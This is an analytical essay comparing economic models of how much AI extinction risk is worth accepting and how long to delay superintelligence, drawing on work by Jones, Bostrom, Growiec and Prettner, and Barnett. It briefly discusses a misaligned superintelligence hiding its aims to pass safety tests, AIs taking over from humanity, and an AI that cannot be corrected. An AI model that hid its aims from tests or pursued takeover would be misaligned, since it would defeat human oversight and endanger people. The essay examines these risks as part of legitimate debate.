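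Jones explains this by saying that mortality and extinction risk are in the same units. With an ordinary risk of death of *m* a year and an extinction risk of *δ* a year, a person's chance of surviving *T* years is e^(−(*δ* + *m*)*T*), so only the sum of the two risks matters to them. Cutting ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year would exactly offset an extinction risk of 0.5% a year. Longer life also drives Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people now alive, in which the break-even risk can reach 97%.

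However, Jones assumes that mortality would stay at 1% forever without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it anyway, forgoing AI would be worth 438 instead of 325, and the break-even risk for 10% growth would fall back to about 4%. The model therefore supports taking a large risk only if AI would extend life much further than medicine could without it.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the break-even risk. Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%, so population growth more than offsets impatience. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't change mortality, the break-even risk at a gamma of 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, because people have a longer future to lose and would eventually have become rich without AI. If the discount rate including mortality fell to zero, the break-even risk would too.

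If AI halves mortality as well, the break-even risk rises to 91%. The total discount rate, which includes mortality, is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant benefit that lasts forever is worth 1/0.0055, or about 182, years of that benefit at the first rate and 1/0.0005, or 2,000, years at the second. The future with AI is therefore worth about eleven times as much, so even a 9% chance of surviving to have it is worth about as much as the future without AI.

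The 91% depends heavily on what happens to the population. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He argues that longer lives can justify large risks even without this endless growth, and gives an example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population only once, and someone who doesn't discount the future should accept a risk of up to 50% in exchange, rather than 91%.

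These figures also compare building AI now with never building it. Jones recognises that waiting may be better while people can still make AI safer, and says that calculations like his apply once people can't reduce the risk any further. Someone could therefore accept the 91% figure and still want a long delay.

### Is a 10% chance of extinction like losing 10% of people?

Both models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points this out, and says that many people would disagree and that their view could lower the acceptable risk. For a purely selfish person the two are the same, because both mean a 10% chance of dying. But if 800 million out of eight billion people died, the survivors would go on having children and civilisation could recover. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, which on the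 total view is by far the greater loss.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, calculated how the risks of individual death and human extinction affect the weight people give to the future. Suppose that each year a person has a 1% chance of dying from ordinary causes and humanity has a 1% chance of going extinct. A selfish person gives a benefit a century away about 13% of its full weight, because that is their chance of surviving both risks. Eliminating either risk would raise the weight to 37%. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants, in a family that stays the same size, already gives the benefit 37% of its full weight, because new family members replace those who die. Eliminating extinction would raise that weight to 100%, while eliminating ordinary deaths would not change it.

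Jones's 29% depends heavily on this. Suppose AI halved mortality but people had fewer children, leaving the population the same size as without AI. The total number of years lived would not change, and on the total view the break-even risk would return to 4.9%. For a selfish person it would still be 29%, because their own life would be longer. One can therefore justify the 29% figure by the interests of people who want to live longer or by the value of a bigger population, but not by the survival of humanity as a whole.

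Ordinary deaths still matter, however, because a newborn child may keep a family going but does nothing for the person who died. Growiec and Prettner calculate how patient a family should be about consumption, which leaves out what each person loses by dying. Jones's equivalence is fairly reasonable on a person-affecting view, but it fails for anyone who also cares whether humanity continues.

Growiec and Prettner describe a paradox in which the more likely people think extinction is, the less reason they have to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. This resembles Thorstad's point that persistent danger lowers the value of surviving the present century. But Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people expect to reduce the risk, because success would make the future more valuable. That exception covers most of the safety work anyone would want to fund,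 so the paradox is mainly a reason to show people that such work can succeed.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a much more cautious conclusion than Jones. It considers a benevolent planner choosing between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and growth of 30% under an AI that takes over the economy. With a gamma of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With a gamma of 2, the limit is about 0.001%, compared with the 5–7% that Jones found without any gain in lifespan. With a gamma of 1, however, the limit is 45%.

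The planner would also accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it took at least 196 years to do so. This is the same judgement as the 0.28%, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens more than 196 years from now makes up only about 0.28% of the value of a constant stream of benefits. Longtermists would reject that discount rate because it lets a planner be extremely cautious about immediate extinction and still care very little about whether humanity lasts.

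Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Jones's mostly because they value a year of life much more highly. They set the utility of life to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This looks more like an income in dollars than a realistic multiple of subsistence. With a gamma of 1.5, this multiple makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, and with a gamma of 2, about 47,000. Jones's figure is 6. If we keep their growth rates, discount rate and gamma of 1.5 but use Jones's value of life, the break-even risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. So their tiny limits are not good evidence that ordinary attitudes to risk rule out building AI.

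Growiec and Prettner's paper is more persuasive about danger that comes later. Jones assumes that people who survive the arrival of AI are safe from it afterwards. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that starts out with good goals but can't be corrected when circumstances change, and one whose side effects become more dangerous as the economy grows. In their baseline case, if the annual risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never builds the AI. Even with a more realistic value of life, a break-even risk should cover the whole period after adoption.

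They also asked how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe. With a gamma of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Yet the same planner would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were to forgo AI. The two answers are consistent because growth of 30% a year would soon make people so rich that they could live very well on an eighth of what they produced. Being willing to accept a high risk rather than never build AI therefore doesn't justify being relaxed about safety.

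### Waiting for safer AI

Houlden used Jones's first model to test whether a pause would do more good than harm. In one version, the economy grows at 2% during a six-month pause and at 30% once AI arrives, and the pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helped only when gamma was low and either people discounted the future slowly or the risk fell by the larger amount. At best, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. Otherwise it did slight harm, because safety improved too little to make up for six months without rapid growth.

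Houlden then let society choose how long to pause, with the annual risk falling by about 10% or 20% with each year of waiting. At 10%, a five-year pause would reduce the annual risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would reduce it to 0.27%. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile only when safety improved fast and either gamma or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had found choices that were better than similar ones, but not the best available. With the new code, pausing was worthwhile in cases that the first version had missed, so the post's original table is not reliable evidence against waiting.

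A pause also helps in this model only because Houlden assumes that safety improves over time. Houlden acknowledges that a real pause would need investment in safety research, and that waiting might be useful just to find out how dangerous AI is.

### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that people will build AI and asked what they should pay to make it less dangerous. He started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

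The baseline case has a 1% extinction risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones concluded that, with no weight given to future generations, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best amount would be 29.5% of GDP a year. Across ten million simulations with different inputs and no concern for future generations, the best amount averaged 8.1% but was zero in a third of them. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

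The baseline figure of 15.8% of GDP looks far too high on Jones's own assumptions. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending that share for ten years would cost each person about $134,000, while reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. This seems to be because Jones's equation counts the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If we count the full cost, a selfish person facing a 1% risk should spend nothing in the baseline case, since spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would reduce the risk by an amount worth about $25,000.

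There is still a good argument for spending much more. Jones cites a survey of over 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 10%, spending a year's GDP would remove 2.5 percentage points of risk, a reduction worth $250,000 per person. The first few billion dollars might also achieve much more than the model assumes, because nobody knows how effective the money would be. Concern for future generations would strengthen the case.

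### People who expect to lose from AI

Jones's planner adds up everyone's welfare and gives everyone the same consumption. In practice, AI could make the world richer while leaving most people poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this possibility. Chen works at the Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from a specification Chen gave them.

In the model, ordinary households can buy shares in public AI companies but not in private ones, so they can't fully insure themselves against losing their incomes to AI. A singularity raises total consumption by 50%. There is a 70% chance that households' share of the total also rises, and a 30% chance that it halves, which would cut their consumption by a quarter. Development is efficient in that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but with a gamma of 10, households would pay 1% of their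 consumption forever to stop it. If they could buy shares in private AI companies too, they would let development go ahead.

The veto depends on that very high gamma. With a gamma of 10, losing a quarter of one's consumption lowers utility about twelve times as much as even unlimited consumption could raise it, so a 30% chance of that loss outweighs a 70% chance of a gain. With a gamma of 2, as in much of Jones's work, the same gamble would be worth taking. The result also concerns lost income, not extinction. Chen warns in the preface that the formal proof is wrong unless it excludes extinction. The paper's formula gives every life negative utility and counts extinction as zero, so dying out would be an improvement. Jones avoids this by adding a constant to utility that makes life better than death.

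Governments could remove the reason for the veto by taxing the owners of AI and giving the money to households. In one of Chen's examples, a singularity makes the economy ten times larger, but households' share shrinks so much that their consumption halves. A 30% tax on the owners would raise households' consumption to three and a half times its level before the singularity, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the revenue. But households would have to decide whether to allow AI before they received any money, so they would need good reason to believe that a future government would pay them.

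## Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people now alive

In 2003 Bostrom left open how person-affecting utilitarians should weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe. He quantified that trade-off in February 2026, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The calculation covers only people now alive and measures their interests by how long they can expect to live and how good those years would be.

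In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient can expect to live for several more months without an operation. The operation might kill them at once, but if it works they gain many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how much risk the patient will tolerate, how much they care about distant years, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available. Bostrom thinks we are in a similar position, since ageing and disease will kill most of us within a few decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

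That answer is about individuals. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will probably die within about a century, but their descendants can go on living. If somebody builds it and it kills everyone, there will be no descendants. The analogy leaves out this difference because it has only one patient, and a person-affecting view leaves it out too. In the comments on the paper, Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

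### The 97% figure

Bostrom assumes people now alive have an average of 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would still die, for example in accidents, but their life expectancy would be about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years.

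If launching superintelligence has a probability *p* of killing everyone, people now alive can expect (1 − *p*) × 1,400 more years of life by launching it now and 40 by never launching it. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Jones's highest figures for halved mortality and no population growth are far lower because he assumes a much smaller gain in lifespan.

The break-even risk falls sharply if people gain less. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if each of the 60 years were also twice as good as a year today, and to 93% if each were ten times as good.

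The catastrophe probability in this model is the chance of death, so it doesn't include permanent disempowerment. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and that people could then tolerate an even higher probability of misalignment. But that conclusion assumes survivors would have lives worth living. Several readers objected that some futures would be worse than death, and the model doesn't include those futures.

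Bostrom told one reader that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. The figure is only the risk at which life expectancy is the same with or without transformative AI, and it doesn't account for the option of waiting.

### How long to wait

Suppose that safety research lowers the risk by a constant fraction each year. If the risk today is *p*₀, after *t* years it will be *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the rate of progress. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, and let *m*₁ be the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Someone alive today can then expect to live for

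*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁ years.

The first term is the number of years they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

To find the best launch date, we set the derivative of *E*(*t*) to zero. Writing *p* for the risk at launch, this gives

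1 − *m*₀/*m*₁ + *p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/*m*₁ = 0, or *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

People should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to this level. If it is already lower, they should launch immediately. Otherwise the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing an 81% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about two percentage points.

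Waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch. The launch date also wouldn't keep moving back, because after one year the risk would be 45% and the formula would give a remaining delay of 8.4 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% | Best delay from 80% |
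| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If progress is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. (One of Bostrom's published values is wrong. For an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, he gives a delay of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

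The model also exaggerates how many people would die during the wait. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population each year, because most people are decades away from a high risk of death. At that rate, the best delay in the example is about 20 years and the risk at launch is 6%. The rate would rise as people now alive grew older, and at 1.2% the best delay is 16 years, with a risk of 10%. On Bostrom's values, then, a delay of 16 to 20 years looks more realistic than nine. The 97% figure doesn't change, because it depends only on average lifespans.

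### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds other features to the model. The table shows how each one changes the example, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The last column gives the break-even risk when the only alternative is never to build.

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch | Break-even risk, now or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
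| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| The same, with risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good, no risk aversion | 4.1 years | 32% | 94% |

A 3% discount rate more than halves the break-even risk because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At that rate, the 1,400 years are worth only about as much as 33 years enjoyed immediately, while the 40 years without superintelligence are worth 18. The 97% figure therefore holds only if a year of life in the thirty-first century matters as much to a person today as next year does.

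A better life after launch is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, the best delay in the example would still be 3.6 years, because people would want to improve their chance of reaching it. When life would improve enormously, discounting can also work in the opposite direction, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

To represent risk aversion, Bostrom uses a gamma of 0.26 for years of life, based on studies of how people value extra years. With this gamma, doubling someone's lifespan makes their life only 1.67 times as valuable, so they would refuse a coin flip between double their remaining years and immediate death. They would still accept a 93% risk of death for 1,400 years if they did not discount the future. But the studies concern lifespans of ordinary length, so we can't learn much from them about how people would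 value a thousand extra years. Someone who thought that all the additional centuries together were worth only as much as their next 40 years would have a break-even risk of 50%.

### Who should want to hurry

The best delay varies widely between people. In the same example, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Poor or miserable people also have less to lose and more to gain than comfortable people.

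Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore usually want an earlier launch. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations, so giving extra weight to the poor does not favor a later launch.

The argument depends on who counts as badly off. The old deserve priority if the misfortune is having few years left, but the young do if it is having lived few years so far. Bostrom tests the second idea by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, with only one dose of the treatment available. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it, and prefers to compare the total length of people's lives.

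On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, about 70 years of life is enough and further years add little. This view would make the best delay much longer, because the old would gain little from superintelligence and the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that people want less of old age mainly because it brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their time, but not that they would risk everyone's life to have more of it.

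### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research will probably not progress at a constant rate. Researchers can only study weaker systems until one capable of superintelligence exists, when they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases, before and after such a system is ready to launch.

In one version, the risk falls by 5% a year in the first phase. In the second phase it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. If the system were ready today with a risk of 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years, which covers the two periods when the risk falls fastest. The risk at launch would still be 26%.

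If the system is five years away, the best course in Bostrom's model is to get there as fast as possible and then pause for the same 1.3 years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress, for which he gives plausible reasons but no measurements, and on whether developers would actually pause. If they launched without a pause, the risk would be 50% if they had skipped the first five years and 39% if they had taken them in full. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it may have little time to spend on safety before a competitor catches up.

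The world might also become more dangerous while people wait, for example if weaker AI helped someone make biological weapons. Bostrom represents this by doubling the death rate during the second phase. If the system were ready today with a risk of 80%, this change would shorten the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6.

Developers will not know the risk exactly, so another version of the model includes safety tests. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work lowers the risk by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass four times out of five.

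Even tests this crude are useful, because developers can launch early after a series of passes and wait longer after failures. In one case, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about five, lower the average risk from 23% to 21%, and leave people 3.6% better off. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, raise the risk from 15% to 17%, and leave people 3% better off.

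These gains assume that a dangerous system can't cheat on tests. The mathematician Haggstrom warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its aims. If it could recognise a test, the most dangerous system might pass most reliably, and each pass would give developers more unjustified confidence.

### Whether people would live that long

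The figure of 1,400 years comes from the death rates of today's young adults, and no existing treatment keeps old people anywhere near as healthy as young adults. Curing most major diseases, which Amodei forecasts AI could do within five to ten years, would not be enough to reach that figure, because people would also have to stop ageing. Haggstrom strongly opposes Bostrom's conclusions, but they disagree mainly about whether to take the risk. He thinks the prospects for radical life extension would be excellent if people built an aligned superintelligence.

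Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need extensive trials and then more time to reach people around the world. Yet in his model, the death rate falls on the day superintelligence is launched. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would presumably need trials too, and researchers might have to follow patients for many years to find out whether a treatment for ageing extended their lives.

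The result changes little even if the treatments arrive long after the launch. If they took 20 years to arrive and people kept dying at 2.5% a year until then, success would be worth about 865 years instead of 1,400. The break-even risk would only fall from 97% to 95%, and the best delay before launch in the example would still be about nine and a half years. But if superintelligence could extend life by at most 20 years, the best delay would be 19.5 years and the risk at launch would be 6%.

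Doubt about whether anyone can stop ageing does not change the result much either. If there is only a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years and otherwise people gain 20 years, success is still worth 194 years on average, and the break-even risk is 79%. This result depends on a small chance of an enormous gain, as did Bostrom's argument about the far future. People who are reluctant to gamble their lives on such a small chance will reject it.

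The break-even risk is more sensitive to what medicine could do without superintelligence. If there is a 20% chance that ordinary research, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, would give people now alive the same 1,400 years, their expected gain from forgoing superintelligence is 312 years and the break-even risk is 78%. If the chance is 50%, the break-even risk is 49%.

One LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates this chance and considers better medicine only as a variation on the main model. But Bostrom does say that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to survive the wait. If the death rate falls to its post-superintelligence level as soon as a system is ready, his best pause at a 50% risk lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to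 14.9 if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. Investment in longevity medicine would therefore save lives directly and also make it less harmful to wait for safer AI.

### What people want besides a long life

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's model leaves out most of what people want. He expects that an ordinary person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not agree even to 1%. He considers it paternalistic to impose a large risk of death on people on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent first.

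Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also thought that the surgery analogy left no room for the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient still makes the final decision, and that calculating the risks can help them make it.

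Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait, but people also love their parents, who have less time, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out. He said AI might help people understand the world better than they do now. He also said the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had planned to include but left for future work that might never appear.

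This last reply is not enough, because many of the people in Bostrom's calculation care about what happens after they die and would count the end of the world as a loss to themselves. Another commenter made the same point and added that if earlier generations had followed this reasoning, they would have risked everything for very small chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago.

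Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The commenter agreed, but said people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction. Someone else cited research by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way. So we shouldn't assume that most people share the longtermist view, but giving humanity's survival no weight at all would be just as strong an assumption.

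Bostrom doesn't base policy recommendations on his models alone. They omit the ways a real pause could go wrong, including by becoming a permanent ban. Kulveit still expected people to quote the paper in favour of faster AI development, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. Haggstrom objects to a different caveat, that the paper considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He calls this a "deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chose to publish first.

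### Giving humanity's survival some weight

One LessWrong commenter tested how much the result depends on ignoring future people. He supposed that people now alive would give up 10% of their life expectancy to wait for a launch that is safer for all later generations. In the worked example, this would extend the delay from 9.4 years to almost 20 and reduce the risk from 19% to 6%. The delay can grow this much because people now alive lose little by waiting somewhat past the date that is best for them.

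We can also add the value of humanity's survival to Bostrom's formula, which he does not do himself. Let *V* be that value, measured in years of life for each person now alive. Humanity survives the launch with probability 1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*), so the quantity to maximise becomes

*E*(*t*) + *V*(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

The risk at which people should launch is now

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r* + *rVm*₁e^(*m*₀*t*)).

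If *V* is zero, this is the same as before. The table uses Bostrom's death rates and a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. The last column assumes that humanity would survive if nobody ever built superintelligence, and that its survival would also be worth *V*. Building now is then worth (1 − *p*)(1,400 + *V*), and never building is worth 40 + *V*.

| Value of humanity's survival, per living person | Best delay | Risk at launch | People now alive who die before launch | Break-even risk, now or never |
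| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 years | 9.4 years | 19% | 21% | 97% |
| 140 years | 10.3 years | 17% | 23% | 88% |
| 1,400 years | 17.0 years | 8% | 35% | 49% |
| 14,000 years | 38.9 years | 0.8% | 62% | 9% |

If humanity's survival is worth as much as 1,400 more years of life for each living person, the best delay is 17 years and the risk at launch is about 8%. Waiting 17 years instead of 9.4 would reduce the life expectancy of people now alive by about 6%. A very small concern for the future, such as a weight of 140 years, hardly changes Bostrom's result.

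A weight of 1,400 years for each of eight billion people comes to about 11 trillion years of life, or 140 billion lives of 80 years each. That is much smaller than Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives for a population that stayed on Earth for a billion years. Counting each of those lives at one seventy-thousandth of its full value would be enough to reach this weight. On the total view, the weight would be vastly greater and the right level of risk would be close to zero.

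The longer delays depend on safety research lowering the risk by 10% a year for decades. In Bostrom's two-phase model, progress eventually slows to 2% a year, and at that rate it takes about 34 years to halve the risk. Other dangers might also destroy humanity during the wait. If the risk from superintelligence stopped falling at 20%, someone with a weight of 1,400 years should still build it eventually, but someone with a weight of 14,000 years should prefer never to build it, provided humanity would be safe without it.

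## Barnett's argument about AI successors

Bostrom's 2003 argument treats the end of humanity as the loss of almost everything valuable that could have happened. Matthew Barnett, who made his case in two essays for effective altruists, thinks this is right about an asteroid but may be wrong about AI. His argument runs as follows:

1. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave nobody to build a future civilisation, so nearly all future value would disappear.
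2. AIs that killed or disempowered humanity could carry on civilisation themselves and settle the galaxy.
3. An impartial utilitarian counts the welfare of every being that has any, so a happy AI matters as much as an equally happy person.
4. We have no good evidence that a civilisation of AIs would contain less welfare than a human one.
5. The astronomical-waste argument therefore gives utilitarians no clear reason to delay AI in order to keep people in charge.
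6. What remains is mainly the interests of people now alive, who might die in a takeover but might also die waiting for better medicine. Barnett thinks their interests favour speed unless the risk is high.

Barnett thinks human extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time. He also accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay, for example by showing that AIs would lack consciousness or would suffer terribly. But he complains that people who want delay rarely argue for such premises, and that for many of them the real concern is preserving the human species.

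### What AI successors do to the break-even risk

Suppose success is worth 1 and a future under AIs that had taken over is worth *b*. As before, *q* is the chance that humanity would reach a full and good future without superintelligence, so forgoing it is worth *q*. The break-even risk is then (1 − *q*)/(1 − *b*). "Any" in the table means that building is better even if a takeover is certain.

| Value of the AIs' future (*b*) | Break-even risk if *q* is 90% | If *q* is 50% | If *q* is 10% |
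| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 13% | 67% | Any |
| 0.5 | 20% | 100% | Any |
| 0.8 | 50% | Any | Any |
| 0.9 | 100% | Any | Any |

If *b* is greater than *q*, a total utilitarian should prefer building superintelligence to never building it, even if an AI takeover were certain, because the AIs would create more good lives than people would without superintelligence.

Forgoing also gives up more value as *b* rises. If *q* is 50% and the catastrophe probability is 50%, building and forgoing are equally good when *b* is 0. When *b* is 0.5, building is worth 0.75, so forgoing gives up a quarter of all possible value. That quarter consists of good AI lives that never happen. However, people who decided against superintelligence could still create conscious AIs with more ordinary abilities and give them good lives, which would raise *q*.

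### Whether the successors would be conscious

A galaxy full of AIs without experiences would contain no happiness, so *b* would be 0 on most views, though some utilitarians count satisfied preferences even where there is no experience. Barnett thinks sophisticated AIs will probably be conscious. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind handles information, which a computer could imitate.

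One of Barnett's critics replied that evolution had to fit learning and thinking into a single brain, whereas AI developers can separate them. When developers train a current model, an outside procedure adjusts it after each attempt, and the model never receives the reward as an input, so it is hard to say what in the model would correspond to pleasure or pain. The critic gave roughly a 20% chance that something like this is right, and called the number made up.

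Philosophers disagree just as much. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, describe a dispute between functionalists, who think any material with the right organisation can be conscious, and biologicists, who think the biological details are crucial. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues from idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, that an AI without a metabolism would be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. If that is true, step 3 of Barnett's argument does not apply to such AIs. But idealism is a minority view, and someone who rejects it needs another reason to accept the same conclusion.

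One way to deal with this uncertainty is to multiply. If there is a 70% chance that AI successors would be conscious, and their lives would otherwise be as good as ours, *b* is 0.7. Barnett answers that AIs might have richer experiences than we do, or produce more welfare from the same energy. If conscious, they would need to produce about 1.4 times as much welfare as we do to make up for the 30% chance that they are not.

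On the total view this multiplication is too simple, because the value of success also depends on whether computers can be conscious. By Bostrom's figures, the Virgo Supercluster could support 10³⁸ computer minds but only 10²³ biological people, so even a 1% chance that computers can be conscious is worth ten trillion times as much as all the biological people. General doubts about machine consciousness lower the value of both success and takeover, which leaves *b* almost unchanged. *b* depends instead on whether the particular AIs that took over would be conscious, in a world where some computers are. Anyone who distrusts arguments based on tiny chances of enormous value will distrust this one too.

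Uncertainty about consciousness is a good reason to treat AIs carefully. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that an AI with no morally relevant difference from a human being would deserve similar consideration, and that we would probably owe it more than we owe a stranger because we had made it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly recommend precaution where AIs might be sentient. But a duty to treat AIs well once they exist doesn't require us to create them, let alone hand the world over to them. The same caution should make us hesitate to replace eight billion people, who are certainly conscious, with AIs that may not be.

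*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) adds the worry that general intelligence may tend to create conditions in which the species that has it cannot flourish. AI successors could have the same problem, and their civilisation might not last long enough to be worth much. That would lower both *b* and *q*, since humans are generally intelligent too. The paper also warns that such AIs might suffer, which could make *b* negative.

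### Whether they would want anything worth having

Barnett argues that a misaligned AI that turns the universe into paperclips, as in the usual picture, might enjoy making them. A person's wish for a luxury watch seems no nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and in both cases the satisfaction could matter even if the object doesn't. He also thinks real AIs are unlikely to have such strange goals, because they learn from human writing and pick up human ideas about what is valuable.

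The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, wants AI successors to have more than satisfaction. He would more readily accept them if they were distinct individuals, and he doubts that many copies of one model working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind. He expects any AI to study physics, since even one that makes paperclips would find it useful, but some AIs' goals may not lead them to art or music. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested comparing AIs to the corporations we create as well as to the children we raise. An automated company that spread through space maximising its profits would be a much less appealing successor than a strange but curious child.

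One critic argued for human control with a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. An AI that serves humanity would give your values a weight of one in a thousand, while an AI that draws its values at random would give them an expected weight of one in a million. So you should greatly prefer the AI that serves humanity, even if most people disagree with you.

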